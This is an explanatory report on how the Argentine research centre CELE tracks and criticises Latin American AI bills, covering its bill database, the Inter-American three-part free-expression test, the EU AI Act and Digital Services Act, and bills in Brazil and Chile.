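# CELE's analysis of AI regulation bills in Latin America

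## CELE, the legal test it applies and the AI bills it has counted

The Centro de Estudios en Libertad de Expresión y Acceso a la Información (CELE) is a legal research centre on freedom of expression, founded in 2009 and part of the law school of the Universidad de Palermo in Buenos Aires. Legislators across Latin America began filing large numbers of AI bills in 2023, and CELE collects these bills and assesses them against human rights law. Its main criticism is that lawmakers tend to follow the European Union in classifying AI systems by risk, and that human rights, particularly free expression, are secondary in laws built this way.

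A small group writes CELE's work on AI. Agustina Del Campo, the centre's director, Ramiro Álvarez Ugarte, its deputy director, and Nicolás Zara, a researcher, wrote its main academic criticism of risk-based law. Matías González Mama coordinates the work on Latin America. With Pérez Aledda and the CELE researcher Lina Palacios Ramírez, he mapped international, regional and national AI rules in *Global AI Governance*. He has also written with Vladimir Garay, a senior coordinator, on deepfakes, images, audio or video made or altered by AI to appear to show a real person or event.

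CELE's staff are advocates as well as scholars. The centre's stated mission is to defend and promote freedom of expression, and its staff file briefs in court cases, answer public consultations and train the people who draft laws. Its November 2025 workshop for Latin American legislators and their advisers drew 134 registrations. Readers should know before relying on CELE's classification of the bills that the team behind it also argues about them in public, though this doesn't discredit the data.

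The data come from the Legislative Observatory, CELE's public collection of Latin American laws and bills that affect expression. According to CELE's *Annual Report 2024* (2024), the Observatory then held 451 laws and 1,508 bills, and CELE assessed each one with experts in the country concerned. CELE's activity report for 2025, *Informe de actividades*, lists 370 laws and 1,907 bills, which is 81 fewer laws and 399 more bills than a year earlier. CELE gives no reason for the drop in laws alongside the new figure. It may have reclassified old entries, and in any case the totals depend partly on how CELE maintains the collection.

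### The three-part test

CELE measures every text in the Observatory against the three-part test of the Inter-American human rights system (the commission and court of the Organization of American States). The test comes from Article 13 of the American Convention on Human Rights, a 1969 treaty. Article 13 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of every kind. A state may not censor in advance, except to control children's access to public entertainments. It may hold people liable after they have spoken only if a law expressly establishes the liability and the liability is necessary to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, or public health or morals.

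The Inter-American Court of Human Rights turned those conditions into three questions, and a limit on expression has to pass all of them.

1. Legality. Does a law set out the limit, in words precise enough for people to know beforehand what they may not say?
2. Legitimate aim. Does the limit serve one of the purposes on the Convention's list?
3. Necessity and proportionality. Would a milder measure protect that purpose equally well, and does the limit cost more in lost speech than it gains? The Court held in 1985 that a limit has to be more than useful or reasonable.

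A hypothetical bill that punishes anyone who publishes "misleading content generated by AI" during an election campaign would probably fail the first question, legality, and the third, necessity, but pass the second, legitimate aim. "Misleading" could cover a parody, a retouched portrait or a clumsy machine translation, and people could not tell in advance which of these is a crime. The aim is easy to defend, since voters have rights and elections are part of public order. On necessity, the sponsors would have to explain why a labelling duty or existing electoral law would not be enough. Many real disputes are likely to have the same result, because the Convention's list of aims is broad and legislators can usually find one that fits.

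CELE also uses the test in court. A post collected in its *Regulación y tecnología* describes a brief asking Colombia's Constitutional Court to apply the test to a bill on violence against women in politics. All twelve countries in CELE's AI database are parties to the Convention, so the test is legally relevant in each.

Risk-based regulation sorts AI systems by the harm they might cause and imposes heavier duties on the higher-risk categories. The EU AI Act is the best-known example. *Regulación sobre inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe* (Gutiérrez and Hurtado, 2026) describes a simplified version in Peru's 2025 regulation, which prohibits systems of "undue" risk, permits high-risk systems with restrictions and leaves the rest under general principles. Classifying a system by risk is different from applying the three-part test, which is used to decide whether the state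 has justified a limit on speech, but a single law can raise both issues.

### The AI database

CELE extended the Observatory to AI bills in 2025. It reported the results in its *Contribución del Centro de Estudios en Libertad de Expresión a la Consulta*, a submission dated 2 March 2026 to the Inter-American Commission's Special Rapporteur for Freedom of Expression, who was gathering evidence on AI. CELE had tracked proposals since 2023 in the legislatures of Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Guatemala, Mexico, Paraguay, Peru and Uruguay. It had found 194 bills and one enacted law, in ten of the twelve countries.

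The activity report for 2025 gives the same totals but places the enacted law "in 1 of the 12" countries. The two statements are consistent if ten countries had bills and one of those had also passed a law. The report also gives the period as 2023 to 2025, so the figure of 194 in the March submission is best read as the count at the end of 2025, even though CELE says it updates the file monthly.

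Anyone can download the file, which CELE calls a matrix. CELE assigns each bill one main topic and up to two secondary ones. Other columns record whether the bill amends an existing law, whether it contains sanctions and of what type, and whether its provisions comply with the three-part test. CELE also notes whether the text could change how platforms moderate content, for instance by placing duties on intermediaries, the companies such as social networks and search engines that carry or organise what other people publish. Such duties can affect speech even when a bill never mentions it, because a platform that faces a fine for a user's deepfake has good reason to delete anything doubtful, including satire.

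The charts in CELE's *Thematic overview of AI regulation in Latin America by country* (2025), which accompany the matrix, show only the main topic of each bill. A bill that protects children by making platforms remove synthetic images therefore appears under one heading, and someone using the charts to count bills that affect platforms would miss it. CELE advises users to consider all of a bill's topics when reading the data. In the submission, CELE gave only the regional total of 194 bills, not the number that fail the three-part test, which would bear most directly on its criticism of the region's lawmakers.

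### Other counts of the same wave of bills

Niubox, a consultancy with teams in Peru, Colombia and Ecuador, counted 193 legislative initiatives in *Desafíos regulatorios de la IA en Latam* (Fernández de Córdova, Forero and colleagues, 2025), almost the same total as CELE. The similarity is a coincidence, since Niubox covered a different period, from January 2021 (two years before CELE's start) to 15 September 2025, and a different set of countries. It included El Salvador, Panama and Venezuela, which CELE leaves out, and left out Bolivia and Guatemala, which CELE includes.

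Niubox labelled each initiative as regulating, enabling or mixed, and found that more than half mainly impose controls, duties or restrictions. Its founder, Óscar Montezuma, calls this instinct to regulate "technopanic" and fears that it will hold back innovation. CELE looked at much the same bills and worries that they do too little to protect rights. The number of bills alone doesn't support either view, and each team's findings were limited by the categories it used.

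Juan David Gutiérrez and Sebastián Hurtado keep a far larger database at the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá. By 3 July 2026 it contained 716 instruments from 23 countries and territories. Brazil has 212, more than CELE's total for twelve countries. Mexico follows with 126, Colombia with 101, Argentina with 95 and Peru with 73. The yearly number of new instruments never passed 38 before 2023. It jumped to 156 in 2023, rose to 216 in 2024 and fell to 206 in 2025.

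Most of the gap comes from what each team counts. Gutiérrez and Hurtado include decrees, court rules, 47 texts from below the national level, and laws on other subjects that deal with AI in passing, and their records go back to 2007. Only 377 of their 716 instruments have AI as the central subject. Of these, 109 are general frameworks and 268 address one specific problem, such as a change to the criminal code. If that share held steady over time, about 300 of the 578 instruments begun between 2023 and 2025 would be centrally about AI. Removing decrees and provincial texts would lower this rough estimate, but it would probably still exceed 194. The five countries that supply 85 per cent of the Bogotá records are all among CELE's twelve, so differences in country coverage can explain little of the remaining gap. Some of it may reflect how each team searches, but only comparing the two datasets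 bill by bill would settle that.

The Center for News, Technology and Innovation (CNTI), which studies how policy affects journalism, asked the narrower question of which subjects AI policies address. For *Journalism's New Frontier* (2025), its researchers read 188 AI strategies, laws and policies from around the world, 80 of them from Latin America and the Caribbean.

| Team | Places and period | What it counted | Total |
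|---|---|---|---|
| CELE | 12 countries, from 2023 | Bills and enacted laws on AI | 194 bills, 1 law |
| Fernández de Córdova and colleagues | 13 countries, January 2021 to September 2025 | Legislative initiatives | 193 |
| Gutiérrez and Hurtado | 23 countries and territories, 2007 to July 2026 | Binding rules and drafts from any branch of government | 716 |
| CNTI | Latin America and the Caribbean | Strategies, laws and policies | 80 |

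Seven of CNTI's 80 texts addressed freedom of expression, while 48 addressed transparency and 43 addressed privacy. Twenty-four addressed manipulated or synthetic content, so at least 17 covered material such as deepfakes without addressing freedom of expression, although rules on such material are the most likely to restrict satire or political criticism. These counts independently support CELE's remark that AI regulation rarely refers to free expression. They fit less well with its broader claim that human rights come second, since CNTI also describes the region's approach to algorithmic bias as centred on human rights. CNTI's 80 texts include non-binding national strategies, so the share of bills that address freedom of expression may differ.

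### What the totals leave out

CELE's figure of one enacted law evidently refers to Peru's 2023 law, which the centre calls the only one in the region dedicated specifically to AI. The twelve countries do not include El Salvador, which also has an AI law in force, according to Fernández de Córdova and colleagues. They also exclude Panama and the Dominican Republic, where legislators have introduced AI bills, according to the Forum on Information and Democracy's *Legislative trends in the regulation of artificial intelligence in Central America*.

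Even within the twelve, the figure holds only for general AI statutes. Gutiérrez and Hurtado list nine Peruvian laws centred on AI, including one from April 2025 that makes the use of AI an aggravating factor in several crimes. Colombia passed a law on impersonation with AI the same year. Across the region, Gutiérrez and Hurtado count 113 approved instruments of all kinds, so "194 bills and one law" does not mean that almost nothing has passed. Such criminal provisions can also affect speech sooner than a general framework still in committee.

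A total also counts Brazil's comprehensive AI bill the same as a one-article change to a penal code. Most of the bills counted will never become law. In the Bogotá data, 165 instruments are already shelved and 423 are still pending, and Gutiérrez has questioned whether legislatures have the "bandwidth" to debate so many drafts seriously. CELE codes each bill as its sponsors presented it, so a clause that fails the three-part test may be removed, or replaced by a worse one, before the final vote.

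The column on the three-part test is the most valuable part of CELE's matrix and the hardest to check. Anyone can see whether a bill contains a fine by reading it, but whether the fine is necessary and proportionate is a legal judgement that depends on the country's other laws and how its courts apply them, and two competent lawyers may well disagree. Work with local experts should help, but CELE's submission does not report how often its reviewers agreed or whether a second person coded the same bills. The test also doesn't apply to some bills. A tax incentive for AI companies, for example, doesn't limit speech, so any overall pass rate would depend on whether CELE counted such a bill as compliant or excluded it.

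The columns CELE describes do not record which regulatory model a bill follows. CELE therefore bases its statement that AI rules show a clear trend towards risk-based approaches on the survey by Gonzalez Mama and colleagues and on its staff's reading of particular texts. Fernández de Córdova and colleagues also list risk-based governance, with the EU AI Act as its reference, among the patterns common to the region. Whether such laws make human rights secondary depends on how they work, which CELE addresses through legal argument.

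## The argument against copying Europe's risk-based model

In 2024 the European Union adopted the AI Act, the first binding law to cover AI in general. CELE's criticism of it is largely about who decides how much risk is acceptable. European legislators made some of those decisions themselves and left others to companies.

### How the AI Act works

*Gobernanza global de la IA* (González Mama, Pérez Aledda and Palacios, 2025), the Spanish version of a survey of AI rules, describes the Act's provisions at length. The Act treats AI systems in roughly five ways.

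| Category | Examples | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring, subliminal manipulation, inferring emotions at work or school | A ban, with exceptions |
| High-risk systems | AI for recruitment, education, credit, border control or the courts | Risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight |
| Systems with transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes | People must know that they are dealing with AI |
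| General-purpose models | Large models that can perform many tasks | Technical documentation and copyright compliance, plus testing and incident reports if the model poses "systemic risk" |
| Everything else | Spam filters, video games | Voluntary codes of conduct |

The exceptions to the Act's bans are important to CELE's case. The Act bans police from identifying people in public in real time by their faces or other biometric data, except to find particular victims of kidnapping or trafficking, to stop an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find someone suspected of a crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Police need authorisation from a court or an independent authority and must limit the search by time, place and person, though they can postpone some of these steps in an emergency. The Act also bans software that uses a personality profile alone to predict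 whether someone will commit a crime, but police may use software to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts.

A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The provider (the company that puts the system on the market) can itself take a listed system out of the category if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it has little influence on the final decision. A firm whose tool only puts job applications into a common format might do this. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

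Some users of high-risk systems must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using them. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who it may affect, what harm it could do, how people will supervise it and what will happen if the harm occurs. This duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price certain kinds of insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses AI to screen job applicants does not have to make this assessment.

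The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its bans have applied since 2 February 2025. In April 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a simpler implementation, with possible changes to companies' reporting duties. The timetable for high-risk systems in CELE's survey dates from June 2025, so legislators should take the dates from the Act's current text. A bill modelled on the 2024 text may also copy duties that the EU has since decided to lighten.

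### Who weighs the risk

González Mama and colleagues object to the state using regulation to hand private firms the job of identifying, weighing and mitigating risks without adequate safeguards. They do not object to a company managing the risks of its own products. They want legislators to weigh the risks in an open process that takes account of local conditions. Amnesty International and other groups had complained in April 2024 that letting providers declare their own systems not high-risk could turn classification into self-regulation.

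This objection applies to some parts of the Act more than others. European legislators wrote the bans and the Annex III list, so De Gregorio and Dunn (2022), in *The European risk-based approaches*, described the Act as "top-down", with the law fixing the categories and firms having little discretion. They were describing the Commission's 2021 proposal, and the description fits the final text less well because its exemption for listed systems lets companies do part of the classification. Providers of high-risk systems also have to identify foreseeable dangers, choose measures against them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

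The company decides first, but a regulator may review its decision later. National authorities can demand documents and, where necessary, the source code of a high-risk system, and they can fine the company or take the system off the market. How much protection this gives depends on whether the regulator has the staff and expertise to review these decisions, and a Latin American country that copied the Act would often have to build that capacity from nothing.

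CELE's 2025 request that legislators weigh risks themselves is difficult to reconcile with its earlier position. In a 2023 response to a call for papers from the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy, which it summarised in *Beyond Ethics*, CELE argued that AI is many technologies with different effects, and that large language models and autonomous weapons, for example, need different rules, each tied to the rights at stake. It accepted that thinking about risk helps to solve problems but warned against a "fixed hierarchy of risks". Legislators who weigh risks themselves will probably write some kind of hierarchy into law, and the more flexible they make it, the more they leave companies or regulators to decide. Separate laws for separate uses would ease the conflict but require more legislation.

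### Rights, security and free expression in the Act

González Mama and colleagues' second objection is that the model makes human rights secondary. They point out that the fundamental rights assessment covers few private firms, and that nothing explicitly obliges those who carry it out to ask whether the risks are acceptable under international human rights law. An organisation could accurately describe a likely harm, explain how it would handle complaints, and still go ahead.

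That is a weakness, but "second" is hard to measure. The Act also lets people complain to an authority and ask how an AI system contributed to a decision about them. The survey's own labels show how much depends on judgement. Its comparative table describes the AI Act as based on risk, human rights impact and technical standards, and the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI only as risk-based. Yet the survey's text says the treaty gives human rights the more central role.

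The third complaint is about security and migration. The Act does not cover AI for military, defence or national security purposes. Police, migration and border authorities register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. A person wrongly flagged by such a system at a border may never learn that it exists, and so has little chance of challenging it.

But risk classification probably does not cause this gap. The Council of Europe treaty also excludes national defence and security, despite its stronger language on rights. Governments tend to want these exemptions whatever the model, and a rights-based bill could contain them too. European human rights law still applies to uses that the AI Act leaves out, although secrecy makes it harder to enforce.

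CELE also finds it striking that the EU AI Act, a long and detailed law, contains so little on free expression. Its most direct rule on content requires labels on deepfakes and on AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Most high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, have little to do with speech, so the omission does no obvious harm there.

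General-purpose models are a more serious case. The Act's preamble lists the spread of "illegal, false or discriminatory" content among the possible systemic risks of these models. Much false content is legal. A developer required to reduce it could train its model to refuse questions about a disputed election or an unproven medical treatment, and users would lose access to lawful information. González Mama and colleagues leave open whether a model's output is itself protected expression, but the users' own right to receive information is at stake either way.

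### Probable harm and necessary restrictions

CELE's full argument about speech concerns a different European law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which was adopted in 2022 and regulates online platforms and search engines. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to elections, public health, minors and fundamental rights, and act to reduce them. Independent auditors check this work every year, and the European Commission can fine the companies.

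*Are Risks the New Rights?* (Del Campo, Zara and Álvarez Ugarte, 2025) starts from the rule that human rights law protects speech, however offensive, unless the law makes it illegal. The DSA does not order platforms to remove legal content, but it obliges them to reduce risks that such content can create, and its codes of conduct suggest measures such as filtering or demonetising it. The paper argues that the state thereby achieves indirectly what it could not lawfully order. It compares this to a law that limits how many copies of a book a publisher may print, which courts would treat as a restriction on expression even though no one has banned the book.

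Del Campo and colleagues then apply the three-part test. They find that the DSA easily meets the legitimate aim requirement, but they see a conflict with the legality requirement because the law does not define "systemic", and neither platforms nor users can tell which content creates a risk that platforms must reduce. Defenders of the DSA answer that vagueness is useful because companies and regulators can refine the goals together as technology changes. Del Campo and colleagues accept that flexibility has advantages, but reply that it gives companies and regulators the wide discretion over speech that the legality requirement exists to prevent.

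CELE's most important point is about proportionality, which has two meanings in this debate. In the three-part test, it requires the mildest measure that works. Under the DSA, a measure must be proportionate to the risk, so a company that reports a larger risk can justify a harsher measure. The company makes this judgement itself, and auditors review its overall conduct, not each removal.

Suppose a platform carries 10,000 AI-made videos of candidates in the week before an election. Five hundred are deceptive, and the rest are parodies or otherwise harmless. Election interference is a severe harm and the platform thinks it is likely, so it deletes all 10,000. Deleting them all could pass as proportionate to the risk. A court applying the necessity test would ask whether labels would have protected voters about as well, and it would count the loss of the 9,500 harmless videos against the measure.

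A careful platform could consider that harm too, because the DSA lists harm to fundamental rights among the systemic risks. Del Campo and colleagues doubt that many will, because companies face large fines for doing too little and the researchers had found no company investigated for doing too much. Their argument from incentives is plausible, but they do not measure how much lawful speech platforms have removed because of the DSA.

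Del Campo and colleagues acknowledge that the necessity test is also difficult to apply to online speech. Courts developed it for individual restrictions, and platforms make far too many decisions to examine each one this way. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek has proposed judging platforms by their overall error rates. Robert Post, another legal scholar, argues that some harm from mass communication is statistical, so no one can trace it to a particular post. He also warns that no existing legal framework can deal with such harm without drastically over-regulating speech. CELE makes a good case that risk assessment is a poor substitute for the three-part test, but it has yet to show how the test would work at the scale of online platforms.

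### The problem of social media

CELE's two lines of criticism are in some tension over social media. González Mama and colleagues call it notable that the AI Act does not treat the AI systems of social networks and other digital platforms as high-risk, given their effect on what people see. Later in the survey, they warn that rules requiring AI systems to silence, ban or demonetise certain content could illegitimately restrict expression.

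If European legislators had added recommendation systems to Annex III, providers would have had to identify and reduce the risks those systems pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. Del Campo and colleagues criticise a similar duty in the DSA. A platform's recommendation system handles speech, so any duty to make it safer would push the company to show less of some lawful content.

The two positions are compatible if CELE wants only certain duties for recommendation systems. Del Campo and colleagues welcome the DSA's rules on transparency, appeals and data access for researchers, none of which requires a company to judge whether lawful content is dangerous. A law could impose those duties without adding a general duty to reduce risk. The survey does not draw this distinction, so a legislator could reasonably read it as a call to put social media on the high-risk list.

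The omission is also easier to defend in Europe, where the DSA already covers the largest platforms. A Latin American country that copied only the AI Act would have the same gap without the DSA to partly fill it.

### The defence of risk-based law

De Gregorio and Dunn argue that risk and rights are compatible foundations for a law. They define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and argue that EU digital law uses it to balance innovation against fundamental rights. On their account, the General Data Protection Regulation (the EU's privacy law), the DSA and the AI Act differ in how much they leave to companies but share this constitutional purpose. Heavier duties for more dangerous systems are a form of proportionality, because a spam filter does not need the same controls as a recruitment tool. A law that imposed the same duties on both would burden small firms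 and do little to protect rights.

In reply to De Gregorio, Del Campo and colleagues agree that rights appear in these laws but say that their function has changed. Under the three-part test, a court judges everything else against rights, and the state has to justify any restriction. In a risk assessment, a right is one interest among several, and a company can trade it off against the others. Del Campo and colleagues also fear what the sociologist Lauren Edelman called symbolic compliance, in which firms create posts and procedures in the name of rights but barely change their conduct.

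CELE has the better argument on speech, because human rights law already sets a special test for restricting expression, and a duty to reduce vague risks can bypass that test. The argument is weaker for a credit-scoring system or a medical device, where the main danger usually comes from the company's own conduct. In those cases, a duty to find and fix errors before they harm anyone may protect people better than a lawsuit afterwards. CELE's case against the DSA therefore doesn't automatically apply to the whole AI Act.

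In a 2026 article, Vargas and De Gregorio find that European risk regulation has moved away from scientific evidence and relies increasingly on constitutional values such as fundamental rights and democracy. This supports the defence's claim that rights have a place in risk law, but it also makes risk assessments harder to check, because damage to democracy cannot be measured the way a toxin in water can. I-CONnect's *Delegated Powers, Political Choices* raises a related objection from EU constitutional law: legislators should not give others wide discretion over contested political values, and managing systemic risk seems to consist almost entirely of exercising such discretion.

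Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, go further than CELE. They argue that the EU regulates AI mainly to manage risk and keep its institutions stable, and that the language of fundamental rights serves as "rhetorical cover". They trace this to Europe's long history of balancing many states against one another, and compare EU and US rules on privacy, cybersecurity, healthcare, labour and misinformation. If they are right, other countries have no reason to presume that the European model is the one for societies that care about rights. Their conclusion supports CELE only in part, because they do not propose a rights-based law as an alternative. Even if the EU regulates mainly for stability, its rules may still protect people from discrimination.

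CELE's researchers think risk-based law can be repaired. In *Bring Rights Back In*, Del Campo, Zara and Álvarez-Ugarte accept that the DSA could help create a platform ecosystem that better respects rights, and they propose defining systemic risk and interpreting each listed risk in line with human rights standards. Their position is fairly close to De Gregorio and Dunn's, but the two groups still disagree about whether regulators and companies will interpret the law that way without a clear instruction.

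### The Brussels effect

These arguments matter in Latin America only if its legislators follow Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to spread its rules beyond its borders. Other states may adopt similar laws, or companies may apply EU rules everywhere because running one global product is cheaper than running several versions.

*Regulatory Modeling* (González Mama and Álvarez Ugarte, 2025) focuses on how states imitate one another. It draws on John Braithwaite and Peter Drahos, who identified seven ways regulation spreads, from military coercion to "modelling", where countries copy a law because it has become the example to follow. Rich countries usually produce the models, since they have more expertise and their laws carry prestige. Politicians or campaigners can cite a foreign law to win support for a reform that faces opposition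 at home. Latin American countries also copy one another. The *amparo*, a court action that protects constitutional rights, spread between them without a European or US model.

CELE thinks the DSA is a strong candidate for copying because governments want an alternative to self-regulation, the EU promotes its approach abroad, and UNESCO has published similar guidelines. CELE warns against importing it without asking whether local institutions could run it. The AI Act raises the same problem, since it relies on technical standards, a European database, expert panels and a supervisory authority in each member state.

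The extent of the imitation is less certain. According to the English version of the paper, recent Latin American bills clearly contain traces of the DSA. In the journal version, González Mama and Álvarez Ugarte (2025) more cautiously describe the idea that the DSA will become a regional model as a hypothesis for which they have partial evidence.

Research on Brazil's "fake news bill", a proposal to regulate social media, shows why it is sensible to be cautious about inferring influence from shared wording. Such wording shows that drafters read a foreign law, but not how much that law shaped their aims. *The Brussels Effect on Digital Platform Regulation*, by Barbosa da Nóbrega and Pelegrini Ratier, compared documents and found that the bill reflected the influence of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). *The Brussels Effect in Brazil*, based on interviews with Brazilian experts who took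 part in the debate, found only a limited effect, even though the May 2023 draft referred heavily to the DSA. One reason was criticism that the DSA did not address local concerns about platforms' liability. An article in Tech Policy Press' *The DMA's Brussels Effect, Tested and Contested* also says the bill took inspiration from the DSA but diverged significantly from it.

CELE has even less evidence on AI. González Mama and colleagues asked whether Latin American countries had replicated any of the world's regulatory models. They compared international bodies, the EU, the Council of Europe, the Organization of American States, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, but didn't include any national bill from Latin America. They also found no dominant model so far. They are therefore making a forecast when they say that the first binding laws will probably have a decisive influence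 on later ones. The forecast is reasonable, particularly because Latin America has contributed only about 5 per cent of AI norms, according to figures they cite.

A bill that sorts AI by risk is not enough to show that legislators copied Europe. Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica and Peru have all endorsed the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI, which already called for risk management, so their legislators could have found the general idea there. A bill that repeats choices peculiar to the EU's AI Act, such as its list of high-risk uses or its exceptions for police biometrics, would be better evidence. Brazil's PL 2338/2023 may be such a bill.

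## What the national bills say and how CELE reads them

Brazil's PL 2338/2023 repeats some of the AI Act's most distinctive provisions, including exceptions for police biometrics, but departs from it on individual rights and online content. CELE does not appear to have published an analysis of this bill or of the comprehensive bills in Chile and Argentina, so readers have to apply CELE's criteria to these bills themselves. Its articles on individual countries deal mostly with police surveillance, election rules, platforms and an earlier set of Colombian AI bills.

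| Country | Main text | Latest known stage | CELE's published work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | PL 2338/2023 | Before the Chamber of Deputies in October 2026 | Articles on the 2024 electoral rules and on platform regulation |
| Chile | Boletines 15.869-19 and 16.821-19, now one bill | Not law by March 2026 | None found on the bill |
| Argentina | Several competing bills | Not law by March 2026 | Criticism of two security resolutions from 2024 |
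| Colombia | Government bill of May 2025 | Not law by March 2026 | Article on seven earlier bills; criticism of police online patrols |
| Peru | Law 31814 and its 2025 regulation | In force | A mention as the region's only dedicated AI law |

The March 2026 dates rest on CELE's submission of that month, in which Peru's was still the only dedicated AI law.

### Brazil

A commission of jurists wrote the base text of Brazil's AI bill in 2022, and Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco introduced the bill in May 2023, according to the lower house's summary, *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (Câmara dos Deputados). The Senate approved it on 10 December 2024 after almost 200 amendments, Brasil de Fato (2024) reported.

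The bill bans systems of "excessive" risk, puts special duties on high-risk systems and places much lighter requirements on most others. *AI Regulation in Latin America*, a comparison of texts from six countries by the US think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists bans on harmful manipulation, abusive social scoring by public authorities, autonomous weapons, predicting crime from personal traits, and systems meant to produce child sexual abuse material. The bill also bans real-time biometric identification in public, with exceptions that include criminal investigations and searches for missing people. It has at least ten criteria for high-risk systems, such as whether the harm is hard to reverse and whether the system is too opaque to oversee.

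The bill gives everyone certain rights whatever the system's level of risk, including the right to know that they are dealing with AI and the right to have discriminatory bias corrected. More rights apply when a system is high-risk or has relevant legal effects. If a bank uses such a system to refuse a woman a loan, she can ask how much the AI contributed to the decision, which data it used and what criteria it applied, though the bank may protect trade secrets. She can contest the refusal and ask for a person to review it. If the bank shows that human review is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, it must offer another effective way to re-examine the decision. She can also take the matter to the authority or the courts.

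These rights address part of CELE's complaint that risk-based laws treat human rights as secondary. The rule on impact assessments, which covers more private firms than the EU's, also helps address it. Organisations that deploy high-risk systems must submit an assessment, and in some regulated sectors the authority can require an outside auditor to verify it.

To meet the duties for high-risk systems, an organisation first has to know that its system is high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a preliminary risk assessment as compulsory for all systems, but Article 12 of the bill, as quoted by CGI.br (Brazil's Internet Steering Committee), says only that a company "may" carry one out. The committee, whose members come from government, business, academia and civil society, supports the bill's risk-based design but thinks an optional assessment contradicts it. It wants "may" changed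 to "must", with a simpler procedure for small firms. A company with a high-risk system still has to meet the high-risk duties if it skips the assessment, but it may not realise this, and the regulator would have no document to check.

CGI.br and CELE describe the model similarly. CGI.br writes that the model transfers risk management from the state to private bodies, and concludes that the law must require those bodies to manage the risk. CELE objects to the transfer itself when adequate safeguards are missing. A compulsory assessment would be one safeguard, though CELE would probably also want it to apply international human rights standards.

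Brazil's data protection agency, ANPD, would coordinate a national system made up of sectoral regulators, a cooperation council and a committee of experts. Building on an existing institution partly addresses CELE's worry about importing laws that local bodies cannot carry out. CGI.br welcomes the arrangement and has commented separately on PL 6.237/2025, a bill on national AI governance.

#### Speech and platforms

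An earlier draft made danger to information integrity, freedom of expression, the democratic process and pluralism a criterion for classifying a system as high-risk. The Senate rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, removed this criterion at the opposition's request, according to Brasil de Fato. Three senators also proposed amendments to take "internet applications", the Brazilian legal term for online services such as social networks, off the high-risk list, according to a Senado Federal document. The list the Senate approved omits social networks' recommendation systems. Article 77 leaves content moderation to separate legislation, and CGI.br wants the Chamber to delete the article so that regulators can deal with moderation systems that harm free expression.

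CELE's criteria support the senators' decision to remove "information integrity" from the test for high-risk systems. CELE argues that the term is not a recognised category in international law and that such a vague standard helps governments to censor. But the same deletion also removed the reference to freedom of expression, so a system that wrongly silences lawful speech no longer counts as high-risk for that reason.

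Article 77 is also difficult to judge. Deleting it would let a regulator demand better safeguards from platforms, but also press them to suppress lawful posts that the regulator considers risky. That possibility is CELE's main objection to the EU's Digital Services Act. CELE's past work suggests it would prefer a separate law on transparency and appeals. Article 77 permits such a law, but until Congress passes one, users get none of these protections from the AI bill.

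Some Brazilian rights groups share CELE's values and support risk-based regulation. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights organisations, argued in its *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei n° 2338/2023* (2023) that regulation is essential to stop AI from perpetuating structural discrimination, and that responsibility must begin when a system is designed. By August 2025, it was proposing changes to the bill's risk rules rather than a different model (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, 2025). It was concerned, among other things, that large corporate groups could avoid their duties by leaving high-risk development to smaller firms and buying those firms later.

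The coalition and CELE differ mainly because the coalition starts by considering discrimination, while CELE starts by considering speech. Both can be right about the same bill, particularly one that leaves content moderation to another law.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede also says the bill lets a regulator add bans to its list but not remove them. The limit on removals protects people from a regulator that wants to weaken the law. But an added ban that restricted expression could fail the legality requirement of the three-part test.

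CELE has written about Brazil's rules on AI and speech in elections. On 1 March 2024, the Superior Electoral Court published 12 resolutions for that year's municipal elections. They banned deepfakes in campaigns and made platforms liable if they failed to remove certain kinds of content immediately. In the title of its article, CELE asks whether this was judicial activism or a democratic safeguard. By CELE's own criteria, the rules are problematic because a court made them instead of Congress and because they give platforms an incentive to remove too much content.

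#### The bill in the Chamber of Deputies

The bill reached the Chamber on 17 March 2025, according to the Senado Federal's official record, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*. A special committee held 12 public hearings between May and September of that year (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out an immediate vote and made any vote conditional on agreement with the Senate (O Dia, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*, 2026). If deputies change the text, it has to go back to the Senate.

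By July the Chamber had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October deputies were still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). So the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, could still change any of these provisions, including Articles 12 and 77.

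### Chile

Chile's bill combines a proposal by members of Congress with a later one from the government. Some of its wording is close to that of the EU's AI Act. It requires risk management for high-risk systems to be a "continuous and iterative process" throughout the system's life, which is almost exactly the European phrase. People must also know when they are dealing with AI unless this is "obvious" from the circumstances and context, an exception the AI Act also contains.

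Chile's bill differs from Europe's approach in who decides which systems are high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum says that a technical advisory council would identify high-risk and limited-risk systems, instead of the law itself listing them. The council would also advise the science ministry, and a future data protection authority would enforce the law.

The Chilean design gives companies less say over classification, which should please CELE, but it takes the decision away from Congress. Much would depend on whether the council worked in public and included people who know human rights law. Small companies would have seats on it, and free-expression specialists would need to take part too if it ever considered systems that moderate or recommend content.

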